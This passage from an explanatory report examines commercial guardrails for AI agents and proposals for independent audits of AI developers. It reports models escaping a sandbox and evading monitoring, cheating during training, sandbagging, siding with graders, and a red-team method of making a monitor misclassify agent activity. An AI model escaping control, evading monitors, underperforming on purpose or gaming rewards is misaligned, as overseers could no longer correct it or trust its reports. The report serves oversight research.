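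If the detection rate is exactly 98% and the false-positive rate is exactly 0.5%, and the bank receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are hostile, the guardrail catches 980 of the hostile requests and misses 20. It also flags 0.5% of the 999,000 harmless requests, which is 4,995. Only 980 of the 5,975 alarms, or about 16%, are real.

In general, if a share *h* of requests is hostile, the detection rate is *d* and the false-positive rate is *f*, the share of alarms that are real is

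*h* × *d* / (*h* × *d* + (1 − *h*) × *f*).

The result depends heavily on *h*, which the vendor doesn't control and the bank seldom knows.

| Hostile requests in a million | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | Harmless requests flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,800 | 200 | 4,950 | 66% |
| 1,000 | 980 | 20 | 4,995 | 16% |
| 100 | 98 | 2 | about 5,000 | 2% |

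If 1,000 of the million requests were hostile, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be real. Catching all 1,000 attacks without lowering the false-positive rate would raise the share of real alarms only from 16.4% to 16.7%.

An agent causes more false alarms because each request needs several checks. If the guardrail runs ten checks on the hotel refund, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.995^10, or about 5%. At that rate, nearly 49,000 of the 999,000 harmless requests would trigger an alarm.

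Missed attacks matter most when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of getting past the guardrail, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 35 attempts, and an 87% chance in 100.

Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker who sends the same email 35 times will probably get the same verdict each time, while one who learns from each refusal may need far fewer attempts. An attacker who gets past the guardrail may still fail, because the model may refuse or the bank's rules may stop the payment.

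The published rates may also not hold for the bank's own traffic. For instance, Waibl and colleagues found that Lakera's product, at its default setting, had a far higher false-positive rate when harmless requests looked like attacks.

### Delay and cost

By default, NVIDIA's software uses a large model to do the checking. A request that passes therefore needs three model calls in a row, one to check the input, one to answer and one to check the output. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) timed this arrangement on security logs, and the median time rose from 0.31 seconds without the guardrail to 14.14 seconds with it. Requests that failed the input check took only about half a second because the main model never ran, so the long waits affected legitimate requests. The model without the guardrail only had to make a quick classification, so the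 relative slowdown would probably be smaller for a model that writes long replies.

Small classifiers are much faster. In tests by Waibl and colleagues, nearly all of them took less than half a second per check, and all but one of the general-purpose models took longer. Someone waiting for an email wouldn't notice half a second, but a caller talking to a voice agent might notice ten such checks in a row. The bank can hide some of the delay by checking the input while the model works on its answer, but it then pays for answers it throws away.

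Computing is likely to cost far less than staff time. Based on the prices that Waibl and colleagues recorded, checking a million replies would cost about $950 with GPT-5.2 as the judge. With Qwen3Guard, a small classifier that the bank could run on its own machines, it would cost about $86, or $11 if the bank checked replies in batches. Spending three minutes on each of the 5,975 alarms in the example above would take staff about 300 hours.

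### The vendors' case for a separate layer

Vendors point out that a deployer, such as a bank, can rewrite a rented model's instructions and complain to the developer but usually can't retrain the model. *AgentTrust* argues that an external checker needs no retraining and catches mistakes that a trained model still makes. Leading developers run their own filters, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, but Waibl and colleagues note that developers typically use these only around their own models and don't offer them as separate products.

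A developer's filters also enforce the developer's rules, and firms need different ones. A hospital's assistant has to discuss drug doses, which a bank's assistant probably shouldn't do. The bank may want to stop its agent from promising a mortgage rate, which no model developer would consider a safety problem. Even within the bank, an agent that issues refunds needs different settings from a chatbot that gives opening hours.

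One layer can also cover several models. A large bank might use one company's model for email and another's for writing code, and replace both within a year. If all the traffic passes through one gateway, the security team can see it in one place and keep the same rules when the models change. Lakera advertises consistent policies across applications without changes to their code. But one bad setting at the gateway can affect every application at once.

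The vendors' last argument is that they can update a filter faster than a developer can update a model. Check Point says that it updates its detectors daily, and Lakera says that it learns from 100,000 attacks a day on Gandalf, its public game in which players try to trick a model into revealing a secret. A developer can't retrain and retest a large model that often. Lakera also argues that fixed rules soon go out of date, and calls false positives a "credibility killer", so its product adjusts to what is normal for each customer. But if the filter changes every day, the bank's testers will have attacked a different version in May from the one protecting the bank in June.

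These are good reasons to have a separate layer, but somewhat weaker reasons to buy one. The bank could combine a free classifier with NVIDIA's software and write its own rules, including the fixed limits David C prefers on what the agent may do. But it would find it hard to produce a daily supply of new attacks and maintain a full-time team to study them.

### The Binance theft

The deployer also bears the loss when attackers turn its AI tools against it. On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, which denied it. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises the exchange's account of a campaign that began in June. The attackers got into an employee's computer through a fake job interview. On October 20 they used it and one of Binance's internal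 AI tools to take over two other engineers' machines, where they found the access they needed for the theft.

About $2.85 billion of the money was frozen, though not necessarily recovered, according to The National's *Gone in 20 minutes* (2026). Binance replaced its customers' tokens from its own resources.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new part of the attack was the use of the victim's own AI. Segal said of the other steps, "None of it required a model." Segal believes this is the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what attackers can do with the AI tools a company already uses.

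It isn't clear that a guardrail would have stopped the theft. Mynavi News' *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (2026) notes that Binance didn't say in its first report which function of the AI tool the attackers misused. The company has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. A check on the tool's actions might have flagged an attempt to reach a colleague's computer, but the attackers were working from a real employee's machine, so their requests may have looked ordinary. Segal also lists an over-broad permission among the steps of the attack, and narrowing that permission would probably have helped regardless of what the AI tool did.

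Binance says it stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. If this was the only one that got through, its defences as a whole detected just over 98% of the attacks, about the rate Check Point claimed for Lakera.

### Who sells guardrails

The first specialist sellers were mostly start-ups, and large security companies have bought many of them. In 2025 the research firm Forrester counted eight such purchases in 18 months, for more than $2 billion in total. The table shows five of them, with prices and purposes from Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*. Some of the prices are estimates, and Check Point didn't disclose what it paid.

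| Buyer | Start-up | Price | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | about $500 million | Checking AI models within its cloud security service |
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | $650 million | Launching a security product for AI |
| Check Point | Lakera | about $300 million | Guardrails for language models and agents |
| CrowdStrike | Pangea | $260 million | Detecting and responding to attacks on AI |
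| F5 | CalypsoAI | $180 million | Adding AI defences to its application security products |

Forrester thinks the vendors that bought the start-ups wanted skilled people and a quick route to market, and above all didn't want to be the only big vendor with nothing to offer on AI. The start-ups faced tight customer budgets and a growing number of national rules that a small company would struggle to meet. After these acquisitions, a bank may get a guardrail as a feature of the firewall it already owns. Forrester advises customers to ask which features work now and whether those features cost extra.

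Many of these companies sell a test and a filter together. Lakera offered Lakera Red, which tests a system before launch, and Lakera Guard, which filters its traffic afterwards. Palo Alto Networks (2025) combined red teaming and runtime protection in one product when it completed its purchase of Protect AI. Its announcement quotes Leidos, a customer and business partner, on the appeal of a single vendor for the whole job.

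A vendor that sells both testing and a filter can turn each weakness its testers find into a new rule for the filter, but it also has a commercial interest in what the test finds. Even if the vendor is honest, testers who draw on the same attacks as the filter will tend to miss the ones that the filter misses. Lakera, for example, uses its collection of attacks from Gandalf for both its testing and its filter.

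## The case for independent audits of AI developers

A developer that tests its own model has a stake in the result, much like a vendor that tests a system and then sells the filter for it. This conflict of interest is part of the case for independent audits, a case Brundage and colleagues make most fully in a January 2026 proposal. That same month, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched a nonprofit called the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). In *The Launch of AVERI*, he explains that the institute mainly aims to make such audits possible and plans to conduct only pilot audits itself.

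The argument has four premises:

1. Outsiders can't judge a developer's safety claims from public information.
2. Companies that check themselves have a poor record in other industries.
3. Independent experts can verify the claims if they get access to confidential material, under rules that protect it.
4. Verified findings change what companies do.

The fourth premise depends on developers' record of fixing what outsiders report. The first three can be tested without it.

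### What the public can't see

Anyone can read a developer's system card and try its public product, but Brundage and colleagues point out that published results rarely give the exact test conditions or show whether the company softened or left out a bad result. They expect public information to become less useful, for four reasons. Developers may keep some dangerous models for internal use. They may also publish less about dangers and safeguards, to avoid helping criminals. Products will combine several models, so the final answer will reveal less about how the system produced it. And more capable models may deceive their testers or underperform on purpose.

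An incident in July 2026 illustrates the first problem. Models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox, evaded the company's monitoring and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) cites this incident as a reason to let outsiders examine developers' internal systems. Testing OpenAI's public products would not have exposed the gaps in its internal controls.

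One objection is that developers could publish more instead. That would cost less than an audit, and thousands of people could check the material rather than a few auditors. Brundage and colleagues agree that companies should publish more. But a full account of how a filter blocks questions about biological weapons would help people get around it, and somebody still has to check that what a company publishes is true.

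This reply works well for security and for a developer's internal use of AI, but it is weaker for products that anyone can buy. The bank can attack its own customer-service agent and learn a lot about it without an auditor's help.

### Companies that checked themselves

The advocates' main example for the second premise is Boeing. Two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The US aviation regulator had let Boeing certify 96% of the aircraft's parts itself, through employees who were supposed to represent the regulator. In internal surveys, 39% reported undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Congress limited self-certification in 2020.

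An AI developer faces a similar conflict of interest. A safety team that asks for two more weeks of testing delays a launch that the rest of the company is working towards. Brundage and colleagues warn that managers may press the team to test less or approve the model early.

Self-checking works well enough for many products. In the EU, manufacturers of many goods declare for themselves that the goods meet safety rules, and add the CE mark. Outside checking can also fail, as it did at Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from auditing the company and $27 million from advising it. Perhaps checks fail when the checker has money at stake, whether the checker is the company itself or an outside auditor.

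Supporters of independent audits can reply that CE marking backs up the manufacturer's word with other checks. Manufacturers test against agreed standards, keep detailed records and accept legal responsibility, while regulators spot-check products and can order recalls. High-risk products also need a review by an accredited outside body. AI has few agreed standards that a developer could declare it meets. Enron is a reason to keep auditors but make them more independent of their clients, which Brundage and colleagues also want.

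Neither side's examples show how often self-checking fails. Advocates pick well-known disasters, and the aircraft parts that Boeing certified correctly don't prompt reports. The 737 MAX does show how badly self-checking can fail under commercial pressure, which may still justify an outside check if the possible harm is large enough.

### Experts with protected access

Some of the best evidence for the third premise comes from a pilot at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. For example, changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's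 infrastructure.

Experts can also use confidential material to check a company's reasoning. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating AI research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the report with access to non-public material and found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion.

Protecting the material is harder, because both sides have secrets. A tester who sends questions through a developer's interface reveals them to the developer, which could train the next model on them. A developer that hands over its model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, risks theft. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a way around this that AVERI and Google tried in 2026 on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models:

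1. AVERI and Google agreed on the program that would run the test.
2. They sent the encrypted questions and the encrypted model to a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer that can prove which program it is running.
3. The program put the questions to the model inside the enclave.
4. AVERI alone decrypted the answers, graded them and gave Google a confidential report.

The pilot still required trust in Google, because AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code and Google's own services verified the enclave's proof. The model also fitted on a single chip, while larger models need many. The computing overhead was under 5%, and most of the work went into legal agreements and code review.

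The most serious objection to the third premise is that access doesn't help if nobody knows how to measure what is being tested. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) support independent checks but note that an evaluator can correctly apply a method that can't support the conclusion. US drug regulators ask for data showing that a laboratory test is fit for its purpose, but AI evaluation has no established equivalent. In the sandbagging experiment by Taylor and colleagues, testers had access to the models' internals but did no better than chance.

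Advocates can reply that auditors can verify many claims without new science. They can check whether a company's published scores match its logs and whether it followed its own rules for releasing a model. For harder questions, Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to disclose when no reliable method exists and to be able to return a finding of insufficient evidence. A company would then gain nothing by withholding information.

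The third premise is therefore well supported for claims about what a company has done, but audits of claims about what a model will do can only be as good as the tests they rely on.

### Why audit the company as well as the model

An auditor can assess one model correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company that made it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

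An auditor may examine a developer's best-known product and miss a riskier version built for one customer or for the developer's own staff. The audited product may also change. If the developer adds a tool or loosens a filter, the audit's findings may no longer apply, even though the model is the same. Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. For instance, a model that refuses a harmful request in a single chat may carry it out as a series of harmless-looking steps when it runs as an agent. Finally, a company may protect its product well but leave its internal computers poorly secured, and a thief who steals the model's weights can run it without any of the filters the auditor approved.

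To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's models and the systems around them together with its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Records of hardware use can reveal a model that the company hasn't mentioned. Auditors need to understand the company's decision-making because, before relying on a safety document, they need to know who wrote it and what the writers stood to gain from a favourable one.

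Apollo Research would go further and have outsiders examine training itself, including intermediate versions of the model, the training data and the developer's response to warning signs. According to MINT Research, Apollo expects that a model may start to scheme partway through training and then learn to hide it before release, so that tests of the finished model find nothing. In one of Apollo's tests on versions of OpenAI's o3, a late version sided with its grader against the developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. This shows that such tendencies can change a lot during training, but it doesn't confirm Apollo's fear that models will learn to hide them, because the behaviour became more common.

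Even when outside investigators work inside a company, they can be kept from examining a model's training. After the Hugging Face incident, investigators from the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They couldn't query the model involved, and the agreed scope excluded how its behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI's analysis found increasing rates of complex cheating during a training run that contributed to the model, but the outside investigators couldn't check that analysis.

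### More users than any team can imitate

A rough calculation supports Longpre's point that the public has languages and expertise that no in-house team can match. If people use a model in 50 languages and 100 professions, for 20 kinds of task in each, there are 100,000 combinations to test. Fifty testers who each tried 20 combinations a day would need 100 working days to cover them all once, and one attempt would rarely reveal an occasional fault. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading developers average about two months between model releases, so the testers would still be working when the next model came out.

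Outsiders can also spot problems that a developer's own staff might miss. Singapore's AISI used the same kind of enclave to test Gemini with private questions about harmful content in Singapore's context, which a team in California might not have thought to write. Kalkar and colleagues cite a proposal to include people with disabilities in red teams and to test AI in the homes and workplaces where people use it. Brundage and colleagues add that members of a close-knit team may stop voicing their doubts, and that outsiders are a remedy for this groupthink.

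This is a good argument for outside testing, but it supports audits only to a limited extent. A team of ten auditors can't try 100,000 combinations either. Auditors may also think much like the people they audit, because the field is small and many of them share friends and ideas about risk with developers' staff. The argument is stronger for bug bounties and for public flaw-reporting systems, such as the one Longpre and Appel propose. Auditors could still help by checking what the company does with complaints, which are among the records Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see.

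### Four levels of assurance

Two companies may say they have passed an audit even if one auditor spent three weeks with a model and the other spent a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference clear. AALs measure how much confidence an audit justifies, whereas the access levels described earlier (AL1 to AL3) cover only the access a tester gets.

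| Level and duration | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; some internal documents; key staff | Most of what the company says, including that it follows its written policies | The audit found no glaring problems in this system |
| AAL-2, moderate: months at least | Some of the inner workings of key systems; samples of logs and training data; records of decisions and computing; staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't deliberately deceiving the auditor | The company ran the tests it describes and followed its own rules in the areas examined |
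| AAL-3, high: several years | The full workings of all models; continuous monitoring; any process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has no large undisclosed training runs and is very unlikely to be hiding serious safety gaps |
| AAL-4, very high: continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | That nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks or break well-studied encryption | The company is complying, even if it would cheat given the chance |

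The biggest change is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can find mistakes and carelessness, but a company that set out to deceive them would probably succeed. Auditors at AAL-3 should catch most deception. AAL-4 is for cases where neither side trusts the other at all, such as an agreement between the US and China on AI safety.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

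In January 2026 the best existing practice was at AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first audits at that level. METR has since gone deeper, assessing the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Its attack on Anthropic's monitoring also used the kind of inside access that AAL-1 lacks. But one person carried out that attack over three weeks on one part of one company, and AAL-2 takes months and covers much more. Current practice is therefore best described as AAL-1 with some elements of AAL-2. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 could reach AAL-2 if they get enough time and freedom.

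AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible, for three reasons. The first is that auditors would have to know they had seen everything important, and an employee can switch off a safety feature in moments or carry a model's weights out of the building on a USB stick. Compute accounting, which tracks what a company's chips have been doing, is a partial remedy. If auditors can account for 97% of a company's computing, an undisclosed training run on its own chips can have used at most 3%. That would rule out a secret model on the scale of the company's largest, but 3% might be enough to retrain an existing model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

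The second reason is that the information auditors most need is often what the company most needs to keep secret. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove a statement about data without revealing the data, could help, but they still take too much computing to be practical at this scale. The third is that findings at these levels have to remain true after the system changes, so auditors need automatic monitoring to alert them to changes, and most of it doesn't exist yet. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if major investment began soon.

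### Independent verification organisations

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of the auditing. They think governments would struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology, and they don't want one institution to control all AI oversight. A separate body with government backing would inspect the auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects accounting firms in the US.

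The IVO model relies on private experts too, though they would need a licence. In the version that Kalkar and colleagues propose, the company under review has much less control over who they are. If lawmakers decided that an AI agent able to pay out a bank's money needed checking, the process would go roughly like this:

1. An oversight body licenses IVOs for particular kinds of work, such as testing financial agents.
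2. Licensed IVOs submit plans that set out the question, the methods and the access they need.
3. An independent fund, which collects compulsory fees from AI companies, chooses an IVO and pays it as it completes agreed stages of the work.
4. The IVO tests the agent and reports what passed, what failed and what it couldn't assess.
5. The bank can dispute the findings or fix the problems, and the IVO tests the fixes.
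6. Regulators, courts and insurers decide what to do about the findings.

A company that hires its own auditor can look for a more lenient one if it expects a bad report. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if the first didn't give them the top rating. Under the IVO model, a company could object to an IVO that had a conflict of interest or lacked the right expertise, but it couldn't pick the replacement. Brundage and colleagues also see a danger in letting companies choose their auditors, and want research into other ways to pay auditors.

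The two proposals differ more in scope. Brundage and colleagues want a judgement on the developer as a whole. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to cover one version of a system in one use, and to lapse when the system changes substantially. For example, an employer might use the same model to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and only the second use might need an IVO.

This makes the IVO model more useful to the bank, which would get a finding about its own agent. But the IVO would also need information that only the developer has about the underlying model. Kalkar and colleagues would require the developer to share it with the IVO, which would tell the bank how the model performs in its agent without revealing the developer's trade secrets.

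Several US states have begun to create or study parts of such a system, but many of the institutions it needs don't exist yet. For example, there is no accepted qualification for AI evaluators and no independent fund to assign them. Kalkar and colleagues propose licensing IVOs at first on what an oversight body can already check, such as their expertise and quality control, and later requiring validated test methods as researchers develop them.

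## The case for developer-led testing, and doubts about audits

Both developers and critics of the AI industry have objections to independent audits. Many developers welcome outside testers but want to decide for themselves when to invite them and how much to show them, partly because anyone with access is a security risk. Some critics worry that audits will be too weak to change anything and will mostly give companies a certificate to show in court.

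### Developers in the lead

The Frontier Model Forum set out the developers' position in August 2025. It says a developer's own staff first check whether a new model has reached a dangerous level of ability, and then whether the safeguards are good enough. In the Forum's view, outsiders complement this work but don't replace it, and they can serve three purposes.

One role for outsiders is confirmation, or checking the developer's own tests. They might repeat a test whose result was surprising or close to a danger threshold. They might also ask whether a test measures the right thing, since a quiz about pathogens may measure only knowledge of microbiology.

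Another purpose, which the Forum calls robustness, is to see whether the developer's conclusion still holds when outsiders apply their own methods or attack the safeguards. The Forum says a developer's own employees can also do this if they are independent enough of the team that ran the original tests, though that would not be an audit as Brundage and colleagues define it.

The last purpose is to supplement the developer's expertise. The developer may employ nobody who has handled a dangerous virus, and some of the relevant knowledge is classified.

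The Forum would match the amount of outside testing to the risk. For a model well below the danger thresholds, confirming a few of the developer's results may be enough. Good testers are scarce, especially people who understand both AI and a field such as biosecurity, and repeating a developer's tests takes a lot of time and computing power. A rule that every model needs a full audit could therefore keep the best testers busy with models that pose little danger.

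Developers use their own tests to judge how close a model is to a threshold. A developer that underestimates its model will also conclude that the model needs little outside checking, which makes the mistake less likely to be found.

Since 2025, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have gone further and discussed an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release, according to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July 2026, modelled on the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. It could stop a single developer from making some decisions alone, but the industry might still control those decisions, depending on who ran the body.

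### What insiders know

Developers also argue that they know best how to bring out a model's abilities. In 2023, an outside team that later became METR tested one of Anthropic's models. After reading the finished report, Anthropic realised that it could have helped the team find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, quote this example and accept that developers often have the most relevant expertise. But they think a developer could pass on much of the benefit by giving testers better access and more information. The testers would still spend some time rediscovering what the developer already knew, but their independence may justify that.

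Anthropic's example fits this reply quite well. The company wanted to work more closely with the testers, which is a reason to share knowledge with outsiders rather than test without them.

Close collaboration carries a risk, because a developer that knows the test can prepare for it. Volkswagen sold cars with software that recognised the official emissions test, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and weakened the emission controls the rest of the time. Bucknall and colleagues point out that an AI developer wouldn't need software to detect a test. It usually knows when a test is happening and runs the model itself, so it could submit one version for testing and sell another.

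A direct comparison could settle much of this argument. An in-house team and an outside team would get the same model, documents, access and working hours, and each would try to get the model to score as high as possible on the same dangerous tasks. If the outsiders did as well, the insiders' advantage would be mostly information, which a developer can share. If they did much worse, that would be a good reason to leave this kind of test to the developer and have outsiders check its work.

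### Testers as a security risk

A thief who can't break into a developer may find it easier to break into a small nonprofit testing the developer's model. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) map risks like this in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Google supported the project, which drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts.

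The study rates eight kinds of access against the threats each could create. Some threats are familiar, such as theft of the model, jailbreaks, stolen logins and accidental leaks. "Reconstruction" means learning enough about how a developer trained its model to build a similar one. "Manipulation" means altering the model so that it misbehaves for everyone who uses it afterwards. "Lingering access" is access that still works after the test has ended. A high rating means the attack would be much harder without that kind of access.

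| What the tester can reach | High risk | Medium risk |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers to questions | Jailbreaks | Theft, use in real attacks, stolen logins, lingering access |
| Model internals, to read | Theft, accidental leaks | Reconstruction, jailbreaks, use in real attacks, stolen logins |
| Model internals, to change | Manipulation, jailbreaks, use in real attacks, lingering access | Theft, accidental leaks, stolen logins |
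| Settings, such as the developer's standing instructions | None | Jailbreaks, accidental leaks, stolen logins, lingering access |
| Training data | Reconstruction, accidental leaks | Manipulation, use in real attacks, stolen logins |
| Data and results from evaluations | Accidental leaks | Reconstruction, jailbreaks, stolen logins |
| Connected tools and outside systems | Lingering access | Jailbreaks |
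| Computing infrastructure | Stolen logins, lingering access | Theft, manipulation, use in real attacks, accidental leaks |

Permission to change a model is the most dangerous kind of access in the study, but it is also among the most useful to testers. In the sandbagging experiment by Taylor and colleagues, retraining restored the deceptive models to full performance. A developer that refuses this permission on security grounds therefore withholds one of the better ways to find out what its model can do.

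The table can overstate the risk that testers add. For instance, it lists a medium risk of theft from just asking a model questions, because a rival can train its own model on the answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this. But paying customers can ask questions too, so a tester who uses the public product adds almost nothing to that risk. A tester who gets the model before release, or without its safeguards, adds more.

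Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and say that some of the threats are hypothetical. Most of their real examples don't involve safety testers. The closest is from 2023, when Meta gave LLaMA to approved outside researchers and the whole model ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which access meant for a contractor let unauthorised users reach the company's Mythos Preview model. The contractor wasn't a safety tester, but unauthorised users could exploit a tester's access in the same way.

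The study recommends precautions rather than keeping testers out. Most are routine in computer security, such as hardware keys, logins that expire automatically, background checks on staff and contracts that require testers to destroy data afterwards.

Strict secrecy can also stop employees from talking to testers. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, testers may learn less from OpenAI's staff, whether or not the dismissals were justified.

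### Protecting both sides' secrets

Supporters of outside testing reply that engineers can make deep access secure. Bucknall and colleagues agree that this might be possible but argue that the methods in use in 2025 were inadequate, mainly because they did too little to protect the tester's secrets.

They state the problem in terms of sets. Let *P*_M be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and *R*_E the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. The two sides have a conflict if these sets overlap. There may also be a conflict in the other direction, between what the evaluator wants to keep private, *P*_E, and what the owner needs to know, *R*_M. A mutual privacy problem exists when both overlaps contain something:

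*P*_M ∩ *R*_E ≠ ∅ and *P*_E ∩ *R*_M ≠ ∅.

A developer may want to hide its model's internals, which the tester needs to examine, while the tester may want to hide its questions from the developer. The developer may also want proof that the tester is staying within the agreed limits, and the easiest way to get it is to watch the whole session, which would reveal the questions.

Some security measures make it harder for testers to keep their methods from the developer. Hurel and colleagues recommend logging testers' sessions and reviewing the pattern of their queries, which would protect the developer by exposing those methods. The creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, had already faced this problem when testing OpenAI's o3 model, so they used only a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set off OpenAI's servers.

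A few of the conflicts have simple solutions. A developer could give each version of a model an arbitrary ID number, which would let testers confirm that customers get the version they tested, without revealing how it works. For the harder conflicts, Bucknall and colleagues suggest three lines of work:

- A neutral intermediary could watch the whole test and tell each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but the developer would have to give up some control.
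- Cryptography could prove that a developer isn't recording a tester's questions. Bucknall and colleagues knew of no existing work on this.
- Secure enclaves could protect both sides' secrets. An early demonstration could run only benchmarks, and it revealed the model's architecture to the tester.

The 2026 pilot by AVERI and Google took the enclave approach further by protecting a commercial model as well as the questions, but both sides had to agree on the test program in advance. That requirement suits a fixed list of questions better than red teaming, in which the tester often invents the next attack after seeing the last answer. Secure access is therefore fairly close for standard tests of small models, but further off for the retraining and detailed inspection that worry developers most.

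Better incident records would help show how strong the security argument is. Hurel and colleagues want developers and testers to collect data on which threats materialise, but developers hold most of this evidence and publish little of it. If testers had deep access for several years and no theft was traced to them, developers would find it hard to keep refusing such access on security grounds. Even one stolen model, however, would greatly strengthen the developers' case.

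### False reassurance

The critics' objection concerns how people act on an audit's results. Suppose 100 AI agents are on sale to banks, and 20 of them have a serious fault. A strict audit passes 76 of the 80 sound agents and only four of the faulty ones, so a bank that buys an approved agent has a 5% chance of getting a faulty one. A lax audit passes all 80 sound agents and 18 of the faulty ones, so the chance is about 18%, hardly better than the 20% chance from picking at random.

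A lax audit helps slightly if the bank keeps running its own tests, but does harm if the bank trusts the audit enough to drop them. If the bank's tests catch half of the faulty agents, they reduce the chance of a fault to about 11% without an audit and about 10% with the lax one. If the bank sees the certificate and cancels its tests, the chance rises from 11% to 18%.

One reason to expect lax audits is that auditors have more to examine than they can cover. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR researchers the same access as its employees. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed this, but said that six people can't audit a leading AI developer. In his experience, auditors of large computer systems find real faults in the parts they have time for. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes him calling the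 rest "sampling error dressed up as assurance". He would treat the METR researchers' findings as those of a pilot.

Brundage and colleagues have good reasons to want auditors to look beyond the model, but broader audits will probably produce less certain conclusions. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that moving from one model to a whole system, and then to several AI agents working together, adds more sources of variance to the result.

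Audits may also protect companies in court. Under Fathom's plan for IVOs, developers that volunteer for certification get partial protection from some kinds of legal liability. Scholl calls the plan "catastrophically flawed" in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. Connecticut is setting up a pilot that would approve up to five IVOs. According to LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, certification by these IVOs would help a company in court without shielding it completely. If a certified agent lost a customer's savings, the customer might find it harder to win compensation, even if the audit had been careless.

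Supporters can answer that few companies will join a voluntary scheme unless it offers them something. That is a fair reply if the audit is strict, because the public gets a safer product in exchange for a weaker claim in court. If the audit is lax, the public gets very little in exchange.

Scholl also doubts that customers will insist on strict audits. People who buy a building want it to meet the fire code because they could lose the building in a fire, but a company that buys an AI system may not bear most of the harm the system does. It may therefore prefer a supplier that spends less on safety checks and more on features. Auditors may not lose much from a failure either. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, its accountants faced a fine of $745,000.

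### New York City's hiring audits

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights nonprofit, supports outside assessment if done well. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". The paper gives the example of a law that New York City passed in 2021 and began enforcing in 2023.

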